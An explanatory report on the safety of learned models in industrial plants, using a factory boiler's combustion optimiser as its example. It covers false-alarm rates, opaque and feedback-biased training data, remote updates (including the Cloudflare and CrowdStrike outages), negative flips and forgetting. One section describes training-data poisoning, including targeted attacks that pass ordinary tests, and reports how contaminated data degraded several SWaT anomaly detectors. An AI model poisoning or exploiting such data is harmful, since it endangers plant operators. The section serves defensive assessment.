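The share of true alarms is low because the base rate, which is how often real faults occur, is low. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore tell plant owners to compare a model's false positives with the base rate of true ones. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only one false alarm in 525,600 minutes, so its false alarm rate would have to be about 50 times lower.

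An operator who spends 20 minutes on each alarm loses nearly 18 hours a year to find one fault. After a few months, the operator can reasonably expect the next alarm to be false too, and will probably check it less carefully or silence it. The agencies also warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. If the alarm shut the burner down automatically, the factory would avoid operator fatigue but would have 53 unnecessary shutdowns, each followed by a restart.

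Real plants may tolerate far fewer false alarms than this. Koistinen and colleagues cite a view that even one every six months can be too many. At two false alarms a year, a third of all alarms would be true. Their own detector raised three to four false alarms an hour on the 2017 data, which would add up to about 30,000 in a year.

The calculation counts false minutes, but an operator responds to each alarm as one episode, however many minutes it lasts. The detector's errors are systematic, so they last as long as the conditions that cause them. If they were random and independent, the factory could nearly eliminate false alarms by requiring three flagged minutes in a row before sounding the alarm. But all 53 false minutes might fall on one freezing morning. The three-minute rule would not prevent that false alarm, though it would be the only one the operator had to deal with that year.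 A supplier's error rate per minute doesn't show whether the false minutes are scattered or clustered.

### What a buyer may not know about the training data

Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what was done to it. Training data are opaque to a plant if this record is missing or if nobody on site can see it. Each gap can hide a different problem:

| Unknown | What it could hide in the boiler's optimiser |
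|---|---|
| Source | Readings from a plant whose oxygen probe read too high |
| Labels | "Good combustion" that someone defined by gas use alone |
| Plant type | Boilers with a different burner, or boilers that burn oil |
| Operating range | No readings from cold starts or freezing weather |
| Share of simulated data | Behaviour at low air flow that comes entirely from a simulator |

Secrecy is often legitimate, since operating data can reveal what a factory makes and how. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) uses data from nine factories belonging to one organisation. A data-governance agreement required site names, equipment descriptions and product details to be removed before the analysis. This protects the organisation, but another factory would need those details to judge whether its machines are similar. In chemistry,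 *Automated Batch Distillation Process Simulation for a Large Hybrid Dataset* (2026) notes that data BASF released from an industrial process had far fewer annotations than data sets from universities.

When the training data are opaque, the factory cannot tell which of its own operating conditions are likely to lie in the set E, even if the data are good and the model works very well.

### Why the dangerous states are missing

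Plants produce a lot of data about normal operation but very little about dangerous conditions. Sun and Fink observe that failures in critical systems are rare by design. Suppose a supplier collects two years of readings from each of 100 boilers, and too much air blows out each boiler's flame once every ten years on average. The supplier would have about 105 million minutes of data and about 20 such events, or roughly one every five million minutes.

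Protection systems then cut each event short, and the better they work, the less a model can learn about the states they protect against. When the flame goes out, the fuel valves should close within seconds, so a historian that stores one reading a minute may hold one reading from the event or none. The data don't show what would have happened if the valves had stayed open. Whoever prepares the data may also delete shutdowns because they aren't normal operation.

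Simulators can produce as many examples of dangerous states as needed, but methods that work on simulated data do not always work on real plants. Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025) report in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* that their detection methods gave excellent results on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use for such tests, but very poor results in preliminary tests on a real laboratory plant. The simulated data were more regular because they came from a physical model with some noise added.

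Even with the simulator, a model's training data can be narrow. The simulator has several modes of operation, and *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) cautions that a detector trained in one may not work in another.

Arweiler and colleagues responded by causing faults on purpose. They ran 119 experiments in a small glass distillation plant and matched most of the faulty runs with a fault-free run under similar conditions. This works for a two-litre vessel with experts beside it, but filling a factory furnace with unburnt gas to obtain training data would be too dangerous. For the worst accidents, a supplier therefore has to rely on physics, simulation and small-scale tests.

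### Correlations recorded under an existing controller

More data from normal operation would not cure another problem, which is that someone or something was already controlling the plant when the historian recorded them. Suppose that the boiler's operators used to give the burner more air whenever it was dirty. The records might then contain two typical situations:

- With a clean burner and 15% extra air, the flue gas has 20 parts per million of carbon monoxide.
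- With a dirty burner and 25% extra air, it has 60 parts per million.

No sensor measures how dirty the burner is, so a model trained on these records learns that less air goes with less carbon monoxide. If the optimiser acts on this and cuts the air to 15% while the burner is dirty, the carbon monoxide might rise to 500 parts per million. The operators never let that happen, so it isn't in the records.

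Good control can also hide a strong effect completely. The pressure controller keeps the steam pressure nearly constant by moving the gas valve, so the historian records a valve that moves all day and a pressure that hardly changes. A model trained on this data could show no effect of the gas valve on steam pressure, even though the valve affects it more than anything else in the boiler house does.

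Suppliers often respond by keeping a model's recommendations within the range of past operation. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026) presents an optimiser for cement kilns whose recommended settings were 98% similar to settings the plants had used under similar conditions. In 3,959 trials on two years of operating data, only 21 recommendations failed checks on output and product quality. These results are good for their purpose, and staying within past operation prevents the most extreme extrapolations. But the checks did not cover accidents, and "similar conditions" can include only conditions that somebody measured. The boiler, for example, had run at 15% extra air thousands of times, but never with a dirty burner.

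Engineers can break the false link by deliberately changing the air slightly, at times unrelated to the burner's condition, and recording the results. Such tests take time and use some fuel, and a supplier that works only from old historian data will not have their results. Whether the training data include such tests is therefore one of the most useful questions a buyer can ask, especially since the optimiser's own adjustments will shape the records once it is in control.

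### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to make a model misbehave later. An attacker may want to make the model worse in general, or make it fail only in a situation the attacker chooses. The second kind of attack is harder to find because the model passes ordinary tests. In either case, access to a historian, the supplier's storage or another customer's data could be enough, without access to the boiler house.

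Mistakes can have the same effect. If staff forget to mark the hours of an attack or a fault, those hours enter the training data as normal operation.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested how contaminated training data affects 11 detectors on SWaT data. Each detector learned only from readings that were supposed to be normal. In two tests, the researchers added attack readings equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal ones, chosen either at random or because they looked most normal. In a third test, they added noise to some of the existing readings instead. They set the thresholds and measured the results with clean data.

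| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Lowest F1 in any contaminated test |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network for sequences (LSTM autoencoder) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local density (LOF) | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Nearest neighbours (KNN) | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Neural network for single readings (autoencoder) | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Principal components (PCA) | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Randomly chosen attack readings making up 1% of the training data halved the score of the sequence network and more than halved those of the density and neighbour methods. The noise made little difference. A nearest-neighbour detector compares each new reading with the most similar training examples, so a few attack readings among those examples make similar attacks look normal. Principal component analysis summarises all the training data in a few patterns, which 1% of the readings barely change.

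A buyer who compared only the clean scores would have chosen one of the fragile detectors. But the stable detectors also had a drawback. The isolation forest performed no worse when its training data was contaminated, but even with clean training data it missed 42% of attack readings, compared with 14% for the density method.

The experiment probably overstates the harm to some detectors. For all but the sequence network, the researchers split the readings at random, so an attack reading in the training data could come from the same attack as a test reading, perhaps from moments earlier. A nearest-neighbour method would then find an almost identical match. In other ways the experiment was mild. The researchers did not design the contamination to do the most damage, and they set the thresholds using clean data, which an operator would not have if the whole archive were corrupt. The experiment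 also covers only detectors on one testbed, and does not show how far 1% of bad data would move an optimiser's setpoints.

### Data sheets, component lists and disclosure

A data sheet for a training set would fill in the table of unknowns above: where the readings came from, how people labelled them, which plants and operating conditions they cover, what the supplier removed, and how much came from a simulator. The range of operating conditions is probably the most useful of these to the factory, because its engineers can compare it with the data in their own historian. A supplier can also state this range without naming any customer.

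A list of minimum and maximum values isn't enough, because a combination of readings can be new even if each one is within its range. Dividing each of the optimiser's three inputs into five bands gives 5³ = 125 combinations, and the supplier could state how many training readings fall in each. The factory would then see that the combination of low load and freezing air was empty. With ten inputs there would be nearly ten million combinations, but two years of minute-by-minute readings number only about one million. Most combinations would be empty, some because they are physically impossible and others because they are possible but absent from the data. These counts are therefore much more useful for models with few inputs. They also cannot reveal conditions that no input measures, such as a dirty burner.

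CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant owners to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists the software components in a product, and for information on the supply chain of its AI models. For a learned model, a useful list would also name the data sets and any pre-trained model that the supplier built on. If somebody later found that one data set was corrupt, the supplier could use the list to work out which boilers were affected. The list wouldn't show that a component is good. A digital fingerprint of a data set can show that nobody has changed it since the supplier made the fingerprint, but it wouldn't reveal poisoned data that was already there.

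The agencies also want suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that a model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This may be the most valuable remedy for errors that many sites share. If a cold start exposes a flaw at one factory, a prompt warning could reach the bakery before its next winter. Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep quiet, so the contract should require them to warn customers by a set deadline. The agencies recommend negotiating contract terms on AI features, but a single food factory has much less bargaining power than a national grid operator.

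All three remedies depend on the supplier's honesty and on how much it knows about the training data, which may be little if it bought the data or started from another company's model. If the supplier can't share details without revealing customers' secrets, an independent assessor could inspect the data and report on the gaps. The factory should still test the model on its own records, including readings from before and after major repairs. None of this justifies crediting the model with more risk reduction, because even a complete data sheet describes only the conditions the data cover.

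### The incident record

No well-known published investigation has traced an injury, fire or explosion at an industrial plant to a learned model. The fatal Uber collision in Tempe involved a learned system, but it happened on a public road. The lack of such cases at plants is weak evidence that these models are safe, partly because few of them seem to control plant equipment directly and partly because accident records are badly suited to showing whether a model contributed.

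Investigators often describe an accident by its physical cause. *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) reports the US Chemical Safety Board's findings on an explosion at a Shell plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, in June 2025. Valves opened inadvertently, and flammable gas flowed back into a furnace and exploded, causing about $95 million in damage. The findings don't implicate a learned model. But if a model caused a similar accident elsewhere by recommending the wrong valve, investigators would learn of it only if they asked what had prompted the action and the plant had kept the model's outputs. When a protection system prevents an accident, there may be no public investigation, so an optimiser could make flame-outs five times as frequent for years without appearing in any accident record.

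Counts taken from registers can also be too high. The Machine Record's *Explosion and fire in a treatment vessel* covers an explosion at a hazardous waste plant in Deer Park, Texas, in November 2026. The register has a field for the robot involved, but according to the entry, its sources describe no robot or autonomous machine. Anyone who counted entries without reading them would include an accident with no known connection to AI.

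Even a complete record with no accidents may not show that an optimiser meets the factory's target of 0.001 a year. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent boiler-years without an accident, by the same arithmetic as for the flame detector's tests. Suppliers do not usually publish how many years their models have run, and boilers that share one model version are not independent.

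## Remote updates and the failures they introduce

In a remote update, someone off site delivers and installs a changed model, or new settings for the existing one, over a network. A supplier can replace a boiler's optimiser this way overnight, but a year of safe operation with the old version is weak evidence that the new one is safe. The new version may contain errors from retraining, and a faulty delivery or installation can make even a sound model dangerous.

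### Four kinds of change

An update can change the optimiser's program code, a setting, the model's parameters, or the data processing that prepares readings for the model. All four can alter the air-fuel ratio, but plants tend to control them very differently:

| What changes | Example in the optimiser | Typical control |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | A new routine for reading the gas meter | Tests, release notes and often the plant's approval |
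| Setting | The lowest air-fuel ratio that the optimiser may choose | A password and perhaps a log |
| Model parameters | Numbers fitted to last winter's readings | The supplier's own checks |
| Data processing before the model | Averaging the oxygen reading over five minutes instead of one | Often none at the plant, because the model file is the same |

Plants developed their change procedures when engineers wrote control rules as code, so new behaviour usually meant new code. With a learned model, a new parameter file can change behaviour while the program that reads it keeps the same name and test certificate. Staff and suppliers also change settings and data much more often than code, and fully reviewing every change would take a lot of time.

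A parameter file can even bypass a formal review procedure. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes the US rule for highly hazardous chemicals, which requires written procedures for managing changes but exempts "replacements in kind". The rule would not normally cover a food factory's boiler, but the exemption shows the problem. The rule's text, available on omb.report, defines a replacement in kind as one that "satisfies the design specification". This test is sensible for a valve, but if the optimiser's specification lists only its inputs, its output and a permitted range, every new version satisfies it and none needs a review. Every new version would need a review if the specification required the same output for the same readings. A letter from the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA (2006), added that employers need not keep a file to prove that a change was a replacement in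 kind, so an inspector might find no record of the decision.

A change to the permissions on a database caused a large outage at the internet company Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). A query on that database produced a file listing the inputs for a machine-learning model that estimates whether a web request comes from a bot. After engineers changed the permissions, the query returned duplicate rows, and the file exceeded a limit of 200 inputs. The system sent the file to every machine in the network.

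Machines with the newer software returned error pages. Those with the older software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. For some time, good and bad files alternated every few minutes, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. They restored most traffic about three hours after the first errors by putting back an earlier file and restarting the software. In a boiler house, the older software's kind of failure would be more dangerous, because an optimiser with bad inputs keeps sending setpoints, while one that crashes stops.

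### One update to the boiler, step by step

Suppose that the supplier replaces version 7 of the optimiser with version 8. It first releases a package that contains the new parameters and the code that prepares the readings. This code may not match the plant's sensors. On the boiler's oxygen probe, 4 milliamps means no oxygen and 20 milliamps means 10%. Flue gas with 3% oxygen therefore produces

4 + 16 × (3 / 10) = 8.8 milliamps

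If version 8 assumes a probe whose full scale is 21%, it converts this current to

(8.8 − 4) / 16 × 21 = 6.3% oxygen

Since 6.3% is a believable reading, no alarm sounds. The optimiser cuts the air until the reading falls to 3%, but the true figure is then about 1.4%, which leaves the burner with about 7% extra air instead of 15%.

The supplier signs the package with a secret key, and the boiler's computer checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the package came from someone with the key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it suits this boiler. An attacker could also resend an old, validly signed version with a known flaw. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a system for managing safety updates that includes anti-rollback checks, which refuse older versions. The same check could stop the factory from returning to version 7 in an emergency,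 unless the supplier has a way to authorise it.

The connection may break during the transfer. A damaged file should fail the signature check and leave version 7 running, which is harmless if the supplier notices. The transfer also needs a route into the plant. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) encourages plants to push data out to AI systems so that the systems need no permanent access to the plant's network. Updates have to travel the other way, so the factory would lose much of this protection if it left a connection open for them all month. It could instead open one only for an agreed update.

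An interrupted installation can leave a mixture of two versions. Suppose version 8 takes its inputs in a new order, and the power fails after the installer has replaced the parameters but not the code that prepares the readings. The old code then puts the steam load in the position meant for the air temperature. The number of inputs is still correct, so the software reports no error. Malomgré and Simoens warn that failures often emerge where components run different versions, and that many are silent. The supplier can prevent this failure by installing the complete new package beside the old one and switching to it in a single step.

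The optimiser then restarts. It sends nothing for perhaps a minute, and the air controller holds the last setpoint even if the steam load changes. Version 8 may also start without the recent averages that version 7 had built up. Schindler and colleagues note that the rolling updates common in office computing are a problem for plants that run around the clock. The factory could wait until the boiler is off on Sunday, but version 8 would then produce its first outputs during Monday's cold start, which the training data may hardly cover.

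The new version's first outputs may differ sharply from the old version's last ones. At low load, version 7's output might be 20% extra air and version 8's 10%. Either could be acceptable once the flame has settled, but a sudden step between them disturbs the burner, and testing each version alone would not reveal this. With conventional controllers, engineers use bumpless transfer, in which the new controller starts from the old one's output and moves away from it gradually. At half a percentage point a minute, this change would take 20 minutes.

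The operator may also not know which version is running. If version 8 fails to start and the computer reloads version 7, the screen can still show "8" because the installer has already changed the label. A digital fingerprint of the parameters in memory is much better evidence than the label. If the optimiser logged this fingerprint with every setpoint, investigators could identify which version chose each setpoint.

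A factory should treat a rollback as another change, because the plant may have changed since the older version last ran. Suppose version 8 of a boiler optimiser causes trouble after three months and the factory returns to version 7. If technicians fitted a new burner nozzle and recalibrated the oxygen probe during those months, version 7 no longer matches the boiler. It may be safer to switch the optimiser off and use a fixed air-fuel ratio until someone has checked version 7 against the changed equipment.

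### Better average accuracy can hide new errors

Even an update that installs perfectly can make some outputs worse. Suppose that the supplier runs both versions on the same 10,000 test cases. The old version gets 500 wrong and the new one gets 400 wrong, but the old version had got 150 of those 400 right:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,350 | 150 |
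| **Old version wrong** | 250 | 250 |

The supplier can truthfully report 100 fewer errors, although the update corrected 250 cases and broke 150. Operators may have learned to avoid the old errors, for example by switching the optimiser off during cold starts, but nobody is prepared for the new ones. The total also counts all errors equally. The new version is more dangerous, despite being more accurate, if the 250 corrected errors only wasted gas and 20 of the 150 new ones starve the flame of air.

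Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet their results differed on 10.4% of the images. If each classifier was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of all images without improving accuracy. Training can produce many sets of parameters that have almost the same average error but fail on different inputs.

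An update that improves a model overall can also introduce new errors. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, report an update that cut the error rate on the original image categories from 25.55% to 22.32%. But 6.14% of the images went from right to wrong (negative flips), so about 9.4% went from wrong to right. The update introduced roughly two errors for every three it corrected. In tests on language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. A supplier that releases a small improvement every month should therefore expect many new errors relative to the gain in accuracy. An update can also make a model less resistant to attack, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out.

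Developers can reduce negative flips by training the new model to imitate the old one on cases the old one got right. With this method, Yan and colleagues cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the error rate hardly changed. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports that other researchers set a maximum rate of negative flips, which can be zero, as a condition of training. Such a limit applies only to cases in the developers' data, so if the data include no cold starts, the new version can get worse at cold starts and still meet the limit.

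The new errors are harder to spot while the model is running. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of small language models. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and differences between the two versions' probabilities helped more often on code and harder mathematics, but no sign was best everywhere. Confidence was also much less useful on multiple-choice questions when the test was not limited to those the old model had answered correctly, a restriction a plant could not apply. The researchers then sent the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they discuss, because the old model also gets cases wrong that the new one gets right.

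These experiments used image and language models, so their percentages do not apply to a boiler. An optimiser also outputs a number rather than a right or wrong answer, so the supplier has to decide how far off a setpoint must be to count as an error. The underlying cause still applies, because an optimiser's training also minimises an average.

### One update at many sites

On 19 July 2024, a faulty remote update from the security company CrowdStrike sent more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update contained rules for recognising attacks and did not involve a learned model. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these rules were separate from the company's AI models.

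The definition of these rules had 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule accepted any value for the last input, so the program never had to read it. Then one of the new rules required a specific value. When the program tried to read the missing 21st input, Windows crashed. The company's checking tool had approved the rule because the tool was also written for 21 inputs, and earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the last one.

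CrowdStrike controlled its code much more strictly than its rules. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released new program versions in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Customers had no such choice about the rules, which CrowdStrike described as "configuration data", not code. Its learned models were part of the program releases, so the stricter controls covered them too. This shows that a supplier can handle model updates as carefully as code. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for its rules and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

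The company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. About 99% of the usual number were back online by 29 July, ten days later. Recovery takes longer when many sites fail together because they compete for the same help. If an update disabled the boiler optimisers at 300 factories and the supplier had ten technicians who could each visit two sites a day, the last factory would wait 15 working days. If the failures were spread over a year, nearly every factory would get a visit right away.

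Staged installation gives the supplier a chance to stop. Suppose that a new version has a fault that appears at each boiler about once every 20 days. Installing it on all 300 boilers would cause about 15 incidents on the first day. A trial on three boilers for a week has a 65% chance of revealing the fault:

1 − e^(−3 × 7 / 20) ≈ 0.65

Testing the update on fifteen boilers for two weeks would almost certainly reveal the fault. However, if the supplier ran either trial in July, it would not find a fault that appears only in freezing weather.

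### Update opacity and the boiler operator

An update can also mislead users even when it works as its supplier intended. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine cases in which users cannot tell why a new version gives a different output for the same input. They argue that safe use depends on what users have learned from experience about when a system is reliable and which outputs are unusual. An update can make this knowledge wrong without giving users any sign of it, even if average accuracy improves and the system still meets every legal requirement.

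In one example, a hospital's system advises doctors on where to treat stroke patients. After an update, its average performance is slightly better, but it recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. A doctor who doesn't know this may misjudge the recommendation. The supplier can show that the system stayed within its limits and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

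Ferrario and Hatherley reject three simple responses. Users who hear about every change will be overloaded, users who hear about none will rely on outdated experience, and a supplier that stops updating will leave the system to become less accurate as conditions change. They propose a threshold instead. The supplier measures the system's important properties at deployment, m₀, and again after each update, mᵢ. It informs users if the difference Δ is larger than a chosen limit ε:

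Δ(m₀, mᵢ) > ε

The argument also applies to the boiler operator, who, unlike the doctor, doesn't approve the model's output before it takes effect but still relies on experience to recognise trouble. If the flue gas has always contained about 4% oxygen on frosty mornings, a reading of 2% is a reason to investigate. If version 8 of the optimiser makes 2% normal, an operator who doesn't know this may switch off an optimiser that is working correctly, and one who has merely got used to the low readings may overlook a real shortage of air.

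The threshold's usefulness depends on what the supplier measures. Suppose version 8 reduces the extra air from 15% to 7% at low load in freezing weather, which accounts for 2.5% of the boiler's running time, and changes nothing else. The average falls by only 8 × 0.025 = 0.2 percentage points, so with a limit of 1 point, the supplier would not tell the operator. If it compared the versions separately for each combination of load and temperature, it would find a difference of 8 points. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method determines the right measures, and suggest looking at subgroups.

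The rule has a more basic flaw: it always compares a new version with the system as first deployed. Suppose the factory started with version 7, the supplier told the operator about the change in version 8, and the operator got used to it. If the factory then returns to version 7, Δ is zero and the rule requires no message, even though the boiler's behaviour has just changed by 8 points. Comparing each version with the last one the operator knew about would solve this.

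A useful message would appear on the boiler's screen and say that oxygen will now be lower on cold mornings, give the new normal range, and tell the operator when to switch the optimiser off. The operator doesn't need to know why the parameters changed, but the supplier can keep a fuller record for the factory's engineers.

### The cost of staying on the old version

A factory that refuses updates avoids all these problems but keeps every known fault in the old version, and drift gradually adds new ones. The guidance from CISA and its partners recommends applying updates and patches regularly, and regularly updating and validating AI models.

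Security holes are the strongest reason to update. The factory can work around a known weakness in cold starts by using a fixed air-fuel ratio for the first half-hour of the day. A security hole is harder to tolerate because attackers look for it, and publishing the patch can show them where it is. The factory could disconnect the optimiser from the network until it installs the patch. Cloudflare argues that the architecture around a vulnerability matters more than the speed of the patch. In the boiler house, the most important part of that architecture is the separate burner protection system.

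Security companies have a good reason to send some updates everywhere within minutes. Attackers change their methods quickly, and a patch for a vulnerability they are already exploiting often can't wait for a staged installation. Combustion doesn't adapt to the optimiser, and a burner nozzle wears over months, so a new set of parameters that saves a little more gas can be installed in stages.

The factory can treat security patches and new model parameters differently only if the supplier delivers them separately. If they come in the same package, the factory has to accept an unfamiliar model to fix a vulnerability. It should ask in the contract for patches that leave the parameters unchanged, and for the right to postpone a new model version without losing security support.

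## Retraining in the cloud and the errors it adds

The supplier makes each new version of the boiler's optimiser by retraining it in the cloud on readings from its customers' boilers. Nobody writes down how the new version should behave differently from the old one. The change in behaviour depends on the readings, many of which come from boilers that an earlier version was already controlling.

### The retraining cycle

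Machine-learning operations (MLOps) are the tools and procedures for building, releasing and monitoring models. Schindler and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers write and automate a training procedure, the procedure produces a model, engineers deploy the model, and monitoring shows when to retrain. A central record tracks data and model versions. New data, changed code or a scheduled date can start training, so in an office system the cycle could run without anyone's approval.

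Plants can't simply copy this. Their engineers usually specify, build and test in a fixed order, which leaves little room for continual releases, and they can rarely try a new model on a running process. Schindler and colleagues recommend testing models in isolated environments and fitting updates into existing maintenance. Their testbed imitates a factory with three injection-moulding machines, four robot arms and a conveyor belt. It has its own computing cluster for training, so retraining doesn't have to happen in the cloud. It also has a system that records every training run and model version.

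### Four kinds of retraining

In scheduled retraining, the supplier produces a new version at fixed intervals. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) gives daily or weekly training as examples for industrial processes that drift slowly. The factory knows in advance when the optimiser's behaviour may change, and the supplier has time to examine each version.

Drift-triggered retraining starts when a monitor detects that errors or readings have stayed outside a limit for some time. New versions therefore arrive at unpredictable times, often when the plant is already in an unusual state. The supplier may have only a few days of data from the new conditions, so even its engineers know less about how the model will behave in them.

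In continual learning on the device, the computer beside the boiler keeps adjusting the model's parameters as readings arrive. Two factories that start with the same model file can have different, untested models a week later. This is the clearest case of what EU machinery law calls "self-evolving behaviour". Unless the device saves copies of its parameters, investigators may not be able to tell which model was running when something went wrong.

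A supplier can also train on pooled data from many sites, on a schedule or after a trigger. Only the supplier then sees all the data that shaped the model. A bakery's optimiser can start behaving differently because of something that happened at a food factory, and the bakery's records will contain no explanation.

### The feedback loop

An optimiser that controls a process also limits what its successor can learn about it. Before the food factory installed the optimiser, the oxygen in the flue gas varied with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. This wasted gas, but it recorded how the boiler behaved with more air and with less. Suppose the optimiser now holds the oxygen so steady that the standard deviation is only 0.1 points, and the supplier uses the new readings to estimate how much gas each extra point of oxygen costs. If it fits a straight line, the standard error, which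 is the typical size of the random error in the estimate, is about

standard error = σ / (s × √n)

Here σ is the noise in gas use, s is the standard deviation of the oxygen readings, and n is the number of independent readings. Assume that an extra point of oxygen really raises gas use by 0.5%, that σ is 2%, and that the supplier has 400 readings, one an hour for 17 days:

| | Spread of oxygen, s | Standard error | Range that covers 95% of estimates |
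|---|---|---|---|
| Before the optimiser | 1.0 | 2 / (1.0 × 20) = 0.1 | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| With the optimiser | 0.1 | 2 / (0.1 × 20) = 1.0 | −1.5% to 2.5% |

The standard error has grown tenfold, although the number of readings and the noise are the same. The new model has a 31% chance of learning that extra air saves gas. It is equally likely to learn that extra air increases gas use by at least twice the true amount, which would tend to make the optimiser cut the air too far. To restore the old precision, the supplier would need 100 times as many readings, or about four and a half years of hourly data.

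More readings reduce only the random error. According to *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025), some common estimation methods can miss the true behaviour even with infinite data if a controller was active during recording. One disturbance can affect both the measured result and the controller's response, as with the dirty burner to which operators used to give more air. For example, if the energy content of the gas falls, the boiler burns more gas, but each cubic metre needs less air. The oxygen in the flue gas therefore rises, and the optimiser cuts the air. The records then link less air with higher gas use, however long they are.

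A controller that works well can also hide the ageing of equipment. In a heat exchanger, deposits gradually slow the flow of heat, but the controller compensates by making the hot side hotter, so the outlet temperature hardly changes. In *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025) showed that data recorded under such control doesn't contain enough information to recover a full model of the process unless someone deliberately varies the inputs. They could still estimate the heat transfer coefficient, which reflects the effect of the deposits, because they took the rest of the physics as known. They tested this only in simulation and with a simple controller, but it suggests that a supplier could learn more from data with little variation by estimating a single physical quantity than by refitting a whole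 model.

With continual learning, the same lack of variation can cause a sudden failure. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes "bursting", which engineers have known about for decades in controllers that adjust their own parameters. While the process is steady, small disturbances can push the parameters away from good values without visibly affecting control. Eventually the output starts to swing widely. The swings contain enough information for the parameters to settle again, and the cycle can repeat. According to the same paper, a controller can work well without learning the true parameters. Narrow data may therefore cause no trouble for years, until someone uses them to choose a different setpoint.

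The remedy is to vary the process on purpose. If the supplier switched the boiler's oxygen between 3% and 4% at random each hour, the standard deviation of the oxygen level would be 0.5 points and the standard error would fall from 1.0 to 0.2. The extra air would raise gas use by about 0.25% during the 17 days. This test only adds air, so it is fairly safe but provides no data on the low-oxygen side, where carbon monoxide forms.

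Simulators can also supply the variation. Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Very Exciting*, trained models on data from 64 simulated houses and used them to control the heating in 32 others. Models trained on normal operating data, which stay close to the thermostat setting, did not control the new houses satisfactorily. The researchers then deliberately varied the heating in the 64 training houses. The resulting models beat a conventional controller by 36.9% on a score that combined comfort, heating and smooth operation. They also beat a controller with a simple linear model that kept updating itself, by 6.4%. All 96 houses were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this advantage would remain in real buildings.

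Raisch and colleagues also warn that a model that predicts accurately may still control badly. A supplier could therefore easily miss the effect of the feedback loop. If it tests version 8 on readings collected while version 7 was in control, nearly all of them come from the narrow range in which version 7 kept the process, so version 8 can score very well even if its predictions are poor outside that range.

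### Forgetting

Retraining can also erase behaviour a model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training on new data changes the parameters that produced the old behaviour, and nothing in the new data penalises the loss.

If the factory runs around the clock all winter and the supplier retrains every month on the latest three months of readings, the training data will contain no cold starts by spring. The next version may be excellent at steady load but handle the first start after the Easter shutdown badly, even though the previous version handled starts well. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes this sliding-window method from training on the full history. The full history would keep the cold starts, but it would also keep readings from before technicians replaced the burner nozzle, which no longer describe the boiler accurately.

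The most relevant experiment used a laboratory testbed with a boiler, a turbine and a water-treatment plant. Roy, Talukder and Alam (2026), in *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems*, trained one network to detect cyberattacks on each of the three in turn. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Training method | Boiler score after all three stages | Water-treatment score |
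|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.821 | 1.000 |
| Penalty on changing important parameters (elastic weight consolidation) | 0.814 | 1.000 |
| A similar penalty, calculated differently (synaptic intelligence) | 0.987 | 0.795 |
| Replay of 500 stored examples from each earlier stage | 0.982 | 0.897 |

The boiler score had been 1.000 before the network learned about the turbine and the water plant. Replay preserved most of that score but made the network moderately worse at the newest skill. One of the penalties did not help, and the other protected the boiler score by making the network worse at learning about water treatment. Training on all three systems at once gave the lowest average of any method, 0.786, so keeping the full history does not guarantee good results either. These scores come from a single run of an unusual type of network that communicates in short pulses to save energy,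 and the effects could be much larger or smaller in another model.

Models seem to forget less when conditions change gradually. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), detectors that inspect products in images generally forgot less when the images changed gradually than when the detectors moved between separate tasks. The exception was a detector whose main network stayed frozen, which forgot nothing across separate tasks and almost nothing under gradual change. Burner wear resembles the gradual case, but a cold start differs so much from steady operation that it is probably closer to a separate task.

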